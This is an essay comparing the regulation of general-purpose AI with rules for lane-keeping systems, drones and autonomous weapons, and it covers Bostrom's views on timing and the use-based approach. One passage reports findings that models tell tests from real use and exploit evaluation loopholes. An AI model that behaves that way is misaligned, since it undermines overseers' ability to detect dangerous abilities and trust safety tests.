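# Why regulating general-purpose AI is harder than regulating narrow applications such as lethal autonomous weapons

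## What a rule needs, and what is being compared

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and treaties that governments use to control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with narrow applications, in which an AI system does one specified job in a specified setting. Since 2023 legislatures have also begun to write rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems and models that can do many different tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. A common view in AI policy is that general-purpose AI is much harder to regulate than narrow applications. Lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets on their own, sometimes serve as the example of the easier kind. Whether this plausible view is correct depends on what makes a rule work and on whether general-purpose AI and autonomous weapons are alike enough to compare.

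### One task and many

A good example of a narrow application is the emergency lane-keeping system, which EU law requires in passenger cars and vans. It warns a driver who is accidentally drifting out of the lane and, if necessary, corrects the car's path by steering or by braking individual wheels. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets numerical requirements for the system. The warning function must work at least between 65 and 130 km/h, and the warning must come no later than when the outer edge of the tyre is 0.3 metres past the inner edge of the lane marking. This limit applies to a car drifting sideways at 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second on a straight, flat, dry road, with markings in good condition and no fog. The regulation also defines "flat" (a slope of less than 1% along the road) and "dry" numerically. A technician can therefore determine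 whether a car passes by taking measurements on a test track.

The Commission could also write the limits of the technology into the rule, because it knew what the technology was for. Current systems find the lane by its markings, so the rule does not require them to work where there are no markings. They are bad at telling whether a driver means to cross a dashed line, so the rule requires only a warning there. Even though these systems have one task, the Commission judged their electronics too complex to assess by track tests alone, so manufacturers must also hand over documents on design and validation for a safety audit.

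The same chat model can draft a letter, write computer code and answer chemistry questions that would challenge a graduate student. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that some 30 countries helped to guide, defines general-purpose AI by this ability to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. It reports that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. It also describes the systems' abilities as "jagged", since a model that does well on expert-level mathematics may miscount the objects in a picture. Nobody can write down the equivalent of road conditions for such a model, because its developer does not choose the setting and skill at one task is an unreliable guide to skill at the next.

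The two categories overlap in practice because companies often adapt a general-purpose model to a single job. A tool for summarising medical notes, for example, may be a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. A rule on medical software would cover the tool but not the model's other uses.

### The five parts of a rule

A workable rule needs at least five things: a defined object, so that people can tell what the rule covers; an act that it requires or forbids; a way to test compliance; someone who must answer for a breach; and someone else with the power to enforce the rule. Lawyers would want more, such as a right of appeal.

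The rules for flying drones near airports show how all five work. The American rules for small civilian drones are in *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The object is an unmanned aircraft that weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kg) on takeoff, including anything attached, which anyone can check with a scale. The forbidden act is flying in the controlled airspace around an airport without prior authorization from air traffic control.

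Compliance is close to a yes-or-no matter because the authorization either exists or doesn't. Pilots must request it through one of two online systems, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 6. 14 CFR Part 107, sUAS Operations*. The FAA also publishes maps showing the maximum height at which it can approve a flight without further coordination with the control facility, according to its *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. One person, the "remote pilot in command", is responsible and must be designated before or during the flight.

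The enforcer is the FAA, which can fine an operator up to $75,000 per violation and suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. The FAA (2026) listed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025, and it took action against eight pilots' licences in 2025.

Whether a flight breaks Part 107's airport rule depends on the drone's weight, where it flies and whether the pilot has permission. Nobody needs to know what software the drone runs or why the pilot wanted to fly. Some other parts of Part 107 are less precise, such as the ban on flying in a "careless or reckless manner", which takes judgement to apply. Hobbyists come under a separate statute, but they too need authorization near airports.

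Put the same five questions to the chat model and the answers get worse, though not all at the same rate.

Lawmakers have mostly defined the object of regulation by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, and set a threshold above which legal duties begin. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats compute as fairly straightforward to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, disagree, and also think compute is a poor proxy for danger. The 55-pound threshold for drones is a proxy too, but a stable one, because a heavier drone does more damage when it falls. The link between training compute and what a model can do shifts as developers find new methods.

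I expect a drafter who started from the drone rule to have trouble defining the prohibited act, because general-purpose AI has no equivalent of the airport. An explanation of how a toxic compound forms may serve a student, a safety officer or a poisoner, and the text can be the same for all of them. A rule against giving the explanation would also deny it to the student, while a rule against poisoning would add nothing because poisoning is already a crime.

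California's legislature took another approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill focused on outcomes instead of acts. It defined "critical harms" as certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers of the largest models would have had to write plans for testing and reducing the risk of such harms, and to take reasonable care to avoid them. Reasonable care is a common legal duty, and a court can decide what it requires where a trade has established safety practices, but AI developers have had little time to establish any. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of what the industry does to manage these risks remains voluntary.

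Testing is an even bigger problem, because a chat model has no equivalent of the 0.3-metre line. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Adding safeguards was a sensible response to an inconclusive result, but a rule needs tests that a model either passes or fails.

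The developer of a general-purpose model, the company that builds a product on it and the person using it may all contribute to a harm, which can make responsibility seem unclear. But general-purpose AI has an advantage here, because there are few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time). Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at five to ten, and their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. As long as the work stays that expensive, a regulator of these developers could deal with a small group, whereas the FAA has to deal with anyone who owns a drone.

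The United States is still deciding who should enforce rules on general-purpose AI. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members under a government supervisor. The article says the proposals so far leave out most of the institutional detail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of new regulators, concedes that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Congress could fill this gap by creating and funding an agency, as it did with the FAA, but it cannot produce a reliable test by passing a law.

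### Autonomous weapons and the treaty that covers them

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how this works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the reading matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

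The definition depends on this function and does not require AI, so it includes landmines and, in automatic mode, the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target and software that only advises a commander. The airport rule and the weapons debate therefore concern different things, even if the drones have the same airframe.

Lethal autonomous weapons are already subject to law. In 2019 the parties to the main treaty forum reaffirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to them, which means that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. On the ICRC's reading, commanders must make sure before activating a weapon that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. Existing law therefore already identifies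 a responsible party and forbidden acts. Governments disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, and whether those should be binding.

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1980. Its main text holds general provisions, and its five protocols contain the actual bans and restrictions, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025. Parties need not accept every protocol. The one on blinding lasers had been accepted by 111 states, and the one on explosive remnants by 99.

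The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want. At the review conference of November 2026, most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding.

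The comparison is complicated by the difference between domestic rules and international agreements. The FAA can fine a pilot who never agreed to its rule, but nobody can impose a new CCW protocol on a state that refuses it, however precisely the drafters have defined the weapon. Comparing a domestic drone rule with a hoped-for world agreement on general-purpose AI would make regulating general-purpose AI look hopeless, while comparing the weapons talks with a national law on AI developers might make it look easy. Either result would owe as much to the difference between governing citizens and persuading states as to anything about AI.

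### Where a rule can take hold

Rules for AI come in three main kinds. A use-based rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, whatever model is inside it. A model-based rule applies to a model because of its properties, such as the compute used to train it, before anyone has chosen a use. An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or activity, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based rules for frontier developers.

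Use-based, model-based and entity-based rules differ largely in which part of the rule has to be defined first. A use-based rule starts with the act and can define the object loosely. A model-based rule depends on defining the object correctly, and an entity-based rule depends on naming the party. Rules often combine these approaches. Senate Bill 1047, for example, selected models by their training compute and imposed duties on the companies that made them. None of the three creates a safety test where none exists, but an entity-based rule can at least require a company to show its regulator what it has tried.

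General-purpose AI may be harder to regulate because it is so broad, because too little is known about it, or because someone whose agreement is needed can veto the rules. A lawmaker's best choice depends on which of these is the cause. If it is breadth, better tests will help only so far, and it makes sense to regulate uses or companies rather than the technology itself. Research might fix a lack of knowledge, but it can't remove a veto.

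## Bostrom's case for waiting

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made a wide readership aware of the dangers of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He thought such a system might end human life, but between 2015 and 2018 he said several times that it was too soon for governments to act on superintelligence, though drones and self-driving cars did need rules. His main reason was that nobody knew what governments ought to do.

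### The argument

In May 2015 The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* reported that Bostrom thought it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or global treaties ("premature" is the reporter's word). In February 2018 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that it was "still too early really for governments to get involved in a big way", according to TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018).

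He gave his reasons most fully that year to the writer Martin Ford. When Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked whether he wanted American presidential candidates to talk about superintelligence, Bostrom said "Not really". His statements add up to an argument with four premises:

1. People do not yet understand the problem of controlling a superintelligent system.
2. Nobody can therefore name a concrete thing for governments to do about superintelligence that would clearly help.
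3. Researchers and companies can do a lot of useful work in the meantime without governments.
4. Raising the alarm too early could feed an arms race and make things worse.

Bostrom concludes that people who worry about superintelligence should wait until there is a "clear concrete thing" they need governments to do before pushing for government action.

The first premise concerns what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligent system do what its makers intend. The Register gives two of his examples. An AI told to make paperclips might convert all known matter into paperclips, and one told to make humanity happy might turn everyone into virtual brains with permanently stimulated pleasure centres. Both systems would be following their instructions, with disastrous results. Better instructions are hard to find because the first solutions people think of tend to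 fail under close examination.

That left legislators with little to require. In 2018 nobody could name a feature that would make a superintelligent system safe, let alone one that an inspector could check, so there was no equivalent of the lane-keeping test.

Still, governments can do useful things even if nobody understands the problem. They can pay for research into it, and Bostrom said in Dubai that governments could help this way. They could also make companies report what they are building. The second premise is more convincing if it covers only rules that tell developers how to make superintelligence safe. That may be all Bostrom meant, since he told Ford that he saw no need at the time for "any particular regulations" on the subject.

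The third premise matters because the case for waiting holds only if waiting does little harm. Bostrom told The Register that he could not easily see how an extra million dollars would make a material difference to world peace, but that the same money would be well spent on the control problem. By 2018 the field had much more talent and money than in 2014, though it was still very small.

Bostrom was more tentative about an arms race. Ford had asked him about Elon Musk's remark that superintelligence was a bigger threat than North Korea. Bostrom replied that getting into the subject prematurely, with an eye to a big arms race, could sideline the people who argue for caution and global cooperation. More generally, he worried that competitors who fear losing a race will skimp on safety. He thought Musk's publicity had done good so far, because people used to dismiss the topic as science fiction.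 But he claimed that one kind of alarm could start a race, though he offered Ford no evidence on how often government attention has that effect.

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that the clear request will arrive early enough for governments to act on it. Bostrom himself gave reasons to doubt this. He told the Dubai summit that "we might only get one shot at getting it right", and he told Ford that progress had been faster than expected. In his 2014 book he had estimated that a computer would beat the best human Go player in about a decade if progress continued at its recent pace, but it took two years. These reasons make waiting riskier than it sounds in his conversation with Ford, though they don't make a bad law better than no law.

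### What he asked for instead

Five months after the Register interview, Bostrom spoke at a United Nations meeting on the security risks of new technologies. According to Gizmodo, he told delegates that developers would need ways to control superintelligent systems before building them. He recommended that top mathematicians and computer scientists work in a new field of research on the control problem, and that people who work on AI safety collaborate closely with those who build AI.

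He also asked everyone involved in long-range AI projects to adopt a "Common Good Principle", under which superintelligence would be developed for the benefit of humanity and not only for individuals or private companies. He later told Ford that everyone on Earth will bear some of the risk whether they like it or not, so it seems only fair that everyone should get some of the gains. He added that a credible promise to share would make a race less intense, because the losers would still benefit greatly. But the principle is far from a law, because it doesn't specify how much a developer must share or who would check.

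Bostrom was open to government involvement in nearer-term applications. In Dubai he mentioned the regulation of driverless cars and the privacy of medical data that AI systems analyse. He told Ford there "presumably needs to be a framework" if drones are going to fly all over cities and self-driving cars are going to use the streets. He also thought people who run education systems or set economic policy should take an interest in AI's effects on jobs.

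Bostrom warned Ford that confusion between the near term and the long term causes trouble. Today's general-purpose models are hard to assign to either one, because they are already widely used but, like superintelligence as he described it, poorly understood. He judged it "too early" to regulate superintelligence, and anyone who applies that judgment to the chat models of the 2020s is extending his argument to something he wasn't discussing.

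### Directions for policy

Bostrom did try to work out what good policy on superintelligence would look like. He and two colleagues at the institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, began a paper on it in 2016. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political views, and each arrow shows how someone who holds that view should change their priorities if superintelligence were on its way.

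People disagree, for example, about how much weight the state should give economic equality, and the paper does not try to settle the matter. If a person currently thinks the weight should be X, the question is whether the special circumstances of superintelligence, Y, give that person a reason to change it to f(X), whatever X is. The method is useful only if f follows a pattern, so that each ideology doesn't need a separate answer.

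One pattern Bostrom and his coauthors expect is that greater wealth would broaden support for a guaranteed income. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. World output would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one measures it. A guaranteed income would then cost a much smaller share of output than a comparable scheme would today, so even people who care only slightly about poverty would have more reason to support one.

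Other directions include more work on AI safety, quick progress so that people alive today can benefit, and less social and political upheaval. These directions can conflict. Under "conditional stabilization", Bostrom and his co-authors say that averting a catastrophe might take intensive global surveillance, but they also want individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. A legislator would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and could not work that out from a list of directions.

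"More effort on safety" also does not specify who must do what, how anyone would test it, or who would enforce it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developing concrete policy options will take further work. The paper therefore fits Bostrom's public position. By 2018 he and his co-authors had described the goals of policy in some detail but still had no request to make of a government.

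However, the paper also gives a reason not to wait, which is that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to conceive and implement. Domestically, it warns that governments may rush through bad rules or that good rules may fail to keep up with events. Governments that wait for clarity are less likely to write a bad rule today but more likely to rush one through later.

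### What he said about autonomous weapons

Bostrom's remarks only partly support the usual view that superintelligence is too poorly understood to regulate, while killer robots plainly need rules. When Ford asked whether he supported a ban on weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, Bostrom said it would be good if the world could avoid another arms race, in which countries spend huge sums perfecting killer robots, and that he would prefer people to use AI for peaceful purposes. But he added that when one "zooms in", it becomes "a little bit less clear" what a treaty should ban.

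His example was the proposal that a human must stay "in the loop", so that a drone never makes a targeting decision by itself. He imagined a country that keeps the same system but adds a 19-year-old in Arlington, Virginia, who has to press a red button whenever the word "Fire" pops up on a computer screen. Bostrom doubted that this would differ much from a fully autonomous weapon.

This is an objection to one way of writing the rule. The rule "a person must authorise each strike" names an act, and an inspector could confirm that someone pressed the button. But the 19-year-old complies with it fully while the machine still picks the targets. A better rule would have to specify what the person must know, how much time they must have and whether they can realistically refuse. Those are the questions behind "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much a person must understand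 and decide before a weapon uses force.

Bostrom thought it might be more important to have someone to hold accountable when things go wrong. Existing law already partly provides this by making commanders responsible, at least as the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets it. Bostrom also saw a case for some autonomous weapons. If there are going to be wars, he said, it may be better for machines to destroy machines than for young men to shoot each other, and precise strikes might spare civilians.

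Ford then asked whether there was a role for regulating these technologies, and Bostrom answered "Some regulation, for sure". His examples were mostly civilian. He did not want any criminal to be able to assassinate officials from five kilometres away using a drone with facial recognition. Nor did he want amateurs to cause long delays by flying drones across airports, though the United States already had its airport rule by then. He added that "a form of military framework" would be needed as more drones move through spaces where people travel.

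Bostrom's clear cases for regulation were drones in civilian airspace and self-driving cars. He also wanted some regulation of autonomous weapons but couldn't say what a treaty should forbid. He did not tell Ford that autonomous weapons were easier to regulate than superintelligence, and neither The Register nor TradeArabia reports him as saying so. Bostrom and colleagues mention the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons among the issues researchers had begun to explore, without saying which problem is easier.

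By 2018 campaigners had made a specific demand about autonomous weapons, that a human be kept in the loop, and Bostrom could explain what was wrong with it. But he knew of no demand about superintelligence specific enough to criticise in this way.

### The 97% figure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the subject of timing and asks a different question, which is when humanity should launch superintelligence if it can choose. He compares the launch to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Similarly, he argues, superintelligence might kill everyone alive today, but without it they will all die anyway, mostly of ageing and disease.

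His simplest model has only two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

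(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom presents no clinical evidence that such long lives are possible. The model also gives every year of life equal value, whether someone's 50th or 1,050th, and counts only people alive today.

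The last of these assumptions is the most important. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, once future generations are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He acknowledges this in the working paper but leaves that perspective for later work. A reader who cares about future people can accept all the arithmetic and still want a much longer delay.

Even for people alive today, 97% is not the risk that Bostrom's models would have them accept when waiting is possible. His next model lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses. The best time to launch is

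t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of just over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of waiting would then lose as many expected years of life to ordinary deaths as the added safety would save. A 19% chance of killing everyone is still alarming, but it is far below 97%.

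Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. If they are right, the risk could well exceed 97%, the level above which Bostrom's simplest model also counts against launching. Under his timing model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety research can progress, which are both inputs to his equations.

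Further versions of the model change the best time to launch, but long waits are still seldom best. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, while expecting a much better quality of life afterwards favours an earlier one. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. Bostrom also thinks that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, so a pause does the most good at that point. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means moving quickly towards the capability, then being prepared to slow down before full deployment.

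Bostrom also adds weak safety tests to the model. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any single test four times out of five. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help because the decision-maker doesn't have to fix a launch date in advance and can wait longer if the system fails a test. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

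### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom acknowledges that none of this amounts to a policy. In his models someone can choose the timing, but in reality nobody fully controls it. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Poorly designed regulation may produce "safety theater", in which companies meet formal requirements while the real risks stay the same. Development could move to less scrupulous countries, or into military programmes if the pause exempts national security. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

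Two of his concerns from 2018 return here. One is that a push for a pause may draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and intensify the arms race between countries. The other is that it is difficult to say what to ask for. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing development only when a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it could be hard in practice "to specify sensible criteria with enough precision".

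Bostrom describes one possible agreement far more specifically than anything he offered Ford. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were neck and neck when dangerous systems were about to arrive, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to verify that their biggest AI data centres are idle. It is clear what would have to stop, how inspectors could detect a breach, and which two governments would answer for it. Such an agreement may be easier to specify because nobody would have to prove that a system is safe. But it has no enforcer, and Bostrom says only that it "might be possible" in certain circumstances. He does not call on anyone to negotiate it now.

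Some press coverage presented the working paper as a reversal. *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes Bostrom as the godfather of AI's pessimists who is now heading in the opposite direction. His tone has certainly changed, but much of his position is older. He told The Register in 2015 that he did not want AI research to stop. In 2018 he told Ford that the first developer of superintelligence should be able to pause for six months, or perhaps a couple of years, to check its systems before making them superhuman. That is close to "slow to berth".

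Bostrom has moved further on the role of governments. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he said superintelligence will need a regulatory framework that constantly evolves. If dangerous knowledge becomes available to everyone, he said, societies will have to strengthen their physical and institutional protections, and it is high time to think about this. He listed autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and totalitarian surveillance as misuses of AI to prevent, but did not suggest that autonomous weapons were easier to regulate. He also urged European governments to invest much more in AI and suggested large data centres, partly as a bargaining chip in negotiations.

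Saying it is "high time to think about this" is different from saying it is "too early", but on regulation Bostrom still asks only for thought. His investment advice is concrete, but it is industrial policy, and it is in some tension with his old worry about AI races. He would presumably reply that Europe might be left out of international negotiations over AI if it had no computing power of its own.

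### What would count as a clear concrete thing

The condition that Bostrom gave Ford is still a good test for proposals to regulate general-purpose AI, including ones he has never commented on. A proposal can meet one of its two parts and fail the other. A compute threshold is concrete because it sets a number for developers, but it is worth having only if the duties that begin at that number make people safer. A duty to take reasonable care has the right aim but is not yet concrete.

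To pass the test, a proposal must specify who has to do what and how compliance would be checked, and its supporters need good reason to think that compliance would reduce the danger. The test also applies to a treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule that the 19-year-old in Arlington can satisfy by pressing a button is specific enough, but its supporters lack good reason to think that following it would reduce the danger.

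## The case for regulating uses rather than the technology

Bostrom could not name anything specific for governments to require of superintelligence. Supporters of use-based rules think lawmakers can avoid this problem with general-purpose AI, because governments already know a lot about what to require of hospitals, carmakers and banks. Legislators can regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself, so they can write rules specific to each job even when the system doing it is general-purpose.

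### Harm depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that regulation should focus mainly on how AI is used. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think its risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. They call regulators' emphasis on use over development "appropriate", with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

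Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. The attacker might use AI to search social media for an employee's personal details, write an email using them, and then exploit the account. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email, like a question about a toxic compound, does not show how the sender will use the answer. If the law required the developer to prevent phishing, the model would either refuse a lot of ordinary marketing or fail to stop attackers who split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they catch the message where it does damage, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

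The setting also determines how many mistakes are tolerable. The UK government said in its 2023 white paper that a chatbot sorting an online clothes shop's customer requests should not face the same regulation as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Risk varies within industries too. Power stations are critical infrastructure, but AI that looks for superficial scratches on their machinery is fairly harmless. A single accuracy standard for the underlying model would be too strict for the shop or too lax for diagnosis.

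Existing agencies know these settings and often have strong powers over them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where American regulators set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. But they admit that regulators did worse with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused harm. A use-based rule needs an agency that can recognise the harm when it happens.

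The remaining argument is that regulating the technology burdens harmless uses. Developers of general-purpose models cannot take responsibility for the risks of products they did not plan for. If the law required them to, their safest response would be to restrict their models for everyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that such restrictions fall on the companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them.

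In 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the Oklahoma City bombing with a bill on bomb-making instructions. Her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Under this use-based rule, the same text could be legal for one person to distribute and illegal for another.

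### One model, three jobs

Suppose three people in Britain use the same chat model. One runs a tutoring company, one manages a hospital's emergency department, and one wants to break into a bank's computers.

The tutoring company needs nobody's approval to offer help with algebra. If the model makes a mistake, a pupil may lose a few marks, and a teacher will probably notice. If the company collects information about its pupils, it still has to obey data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces. Consumer law applies if it makes false claims about how well the tutor works.

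The hospital uses the model to help decide which patients a doctor should see first, and a mistake could kill someone. If the triage aid counts as a medical device, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates it. The agency can require manufacturers to remove unsafe devices from the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution, according to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's 2024 response to its white paper consultation.

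A medical regulator also has reason to ask how the tool performs on a ward. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, an American health software company. It seemed accurate when the company validated it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on a diagnosis it was supposed to help make. Epic's tool was narrow, but a general-purpose model in the same job could fail in a similar way, and its scores on general tests would not reveal this.

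A would-be bank robber might ask a model for code to break into a bank's computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which police and prosecutors enforce, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to make tools for doing so. The bank's own security staff might ask for almost identical code to test its defences, which is lawful because the bank has given them permission. The two requests differ in authorisation and intent, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

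Regulating uses therefore provides most of what a rule needs. Each use has a person responsible for it and a body that can enforce the rule, and a hospital's regulator, for example, can require a test that fits the use. Drafters also have less trouble defining what the rule covers. The UK government said it did not need a rigid legal definition of AI because it was not making blanket rules for particular technologies.

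The bank robber is the hardest of the three to regulate, since the police usually arrive after the break-in and may never find a culprit who lives abroad. In 2024 the UK government was still reviewing how far criminal law covered offences committed with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers, unlike hospitals, can use a new capability without a slow process of adoption. They propose "resilience", or preparing society to withstand attacks, for instance by paying people to find software flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, but they require a lot of public investment, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on this is poor.

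Even a good rule on use can stop working as AI gets cheaper. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the example of surveillance in an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine. American law restricts the government's collection of private data, but the government can often buy data from companies and analyse it. Tracking an ordinary person this way used to take too much of analysts' time to be worth doing. AI agents could make it almost free without any change in the law. Congress could respond with another use-based rule that limits the analysis as well as the collection, but someone would first have to notice that the old rule no longer protects people.

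### Reactive government

Ball, who also co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, gave a more general reason for caution on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses.

Ball illustrated the danger of acting sooner with continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by letting a model read far more text at once, in which case the rules would not need to change much. Or they might build a model that constantly rewrites itself as it works, which would bring very different risks. Ball did not want to write rules that assume either approach. Rules on use have an advantage here because hospitals and banks change more slowly than the design of AI models.

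Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats. Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, for example, so governments are right to prepare new encryption standards now. He also wants early work on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and he accepts some rules on developers. He opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 but supported a milder successor, SB 53, partly because new "reasoning" models had convinced him that AI was improving quickly. He therefore broadly supports the use-based position but does not follow it strictly. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

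Several governments have leaned towards regulating uses. The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by use, and California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 partly because it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The UK government adopted the approach most explicitly, under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology". It asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. It argued that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with their work. The existing regulators got no new powers, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned of "significant gaps", according to the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*.

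Within a year the government had acknowledged some of the gaps. In its 2024 response it still preferred use-based rules for the large majority of AI systems. But it said highly capable general-purpose systems "challenge a context-based approach", because they don't fit within any one regulator's remit. Many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against their developers, and the government suggested that new duties on those developers might work better.

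It has not yet imposed them. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that a planned AI bill had become very unlikely. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When members of the House of Lords discussed AI legislation that July, the government pointed to a bill meant to make regulation better for growth and to its AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the government declined to support a proposed ban on superintelligence but left open narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Britain still relies on use-based rules, although its government has explained why they may not be enough for the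 most capable models.

### Harm before anyone has chosen a use

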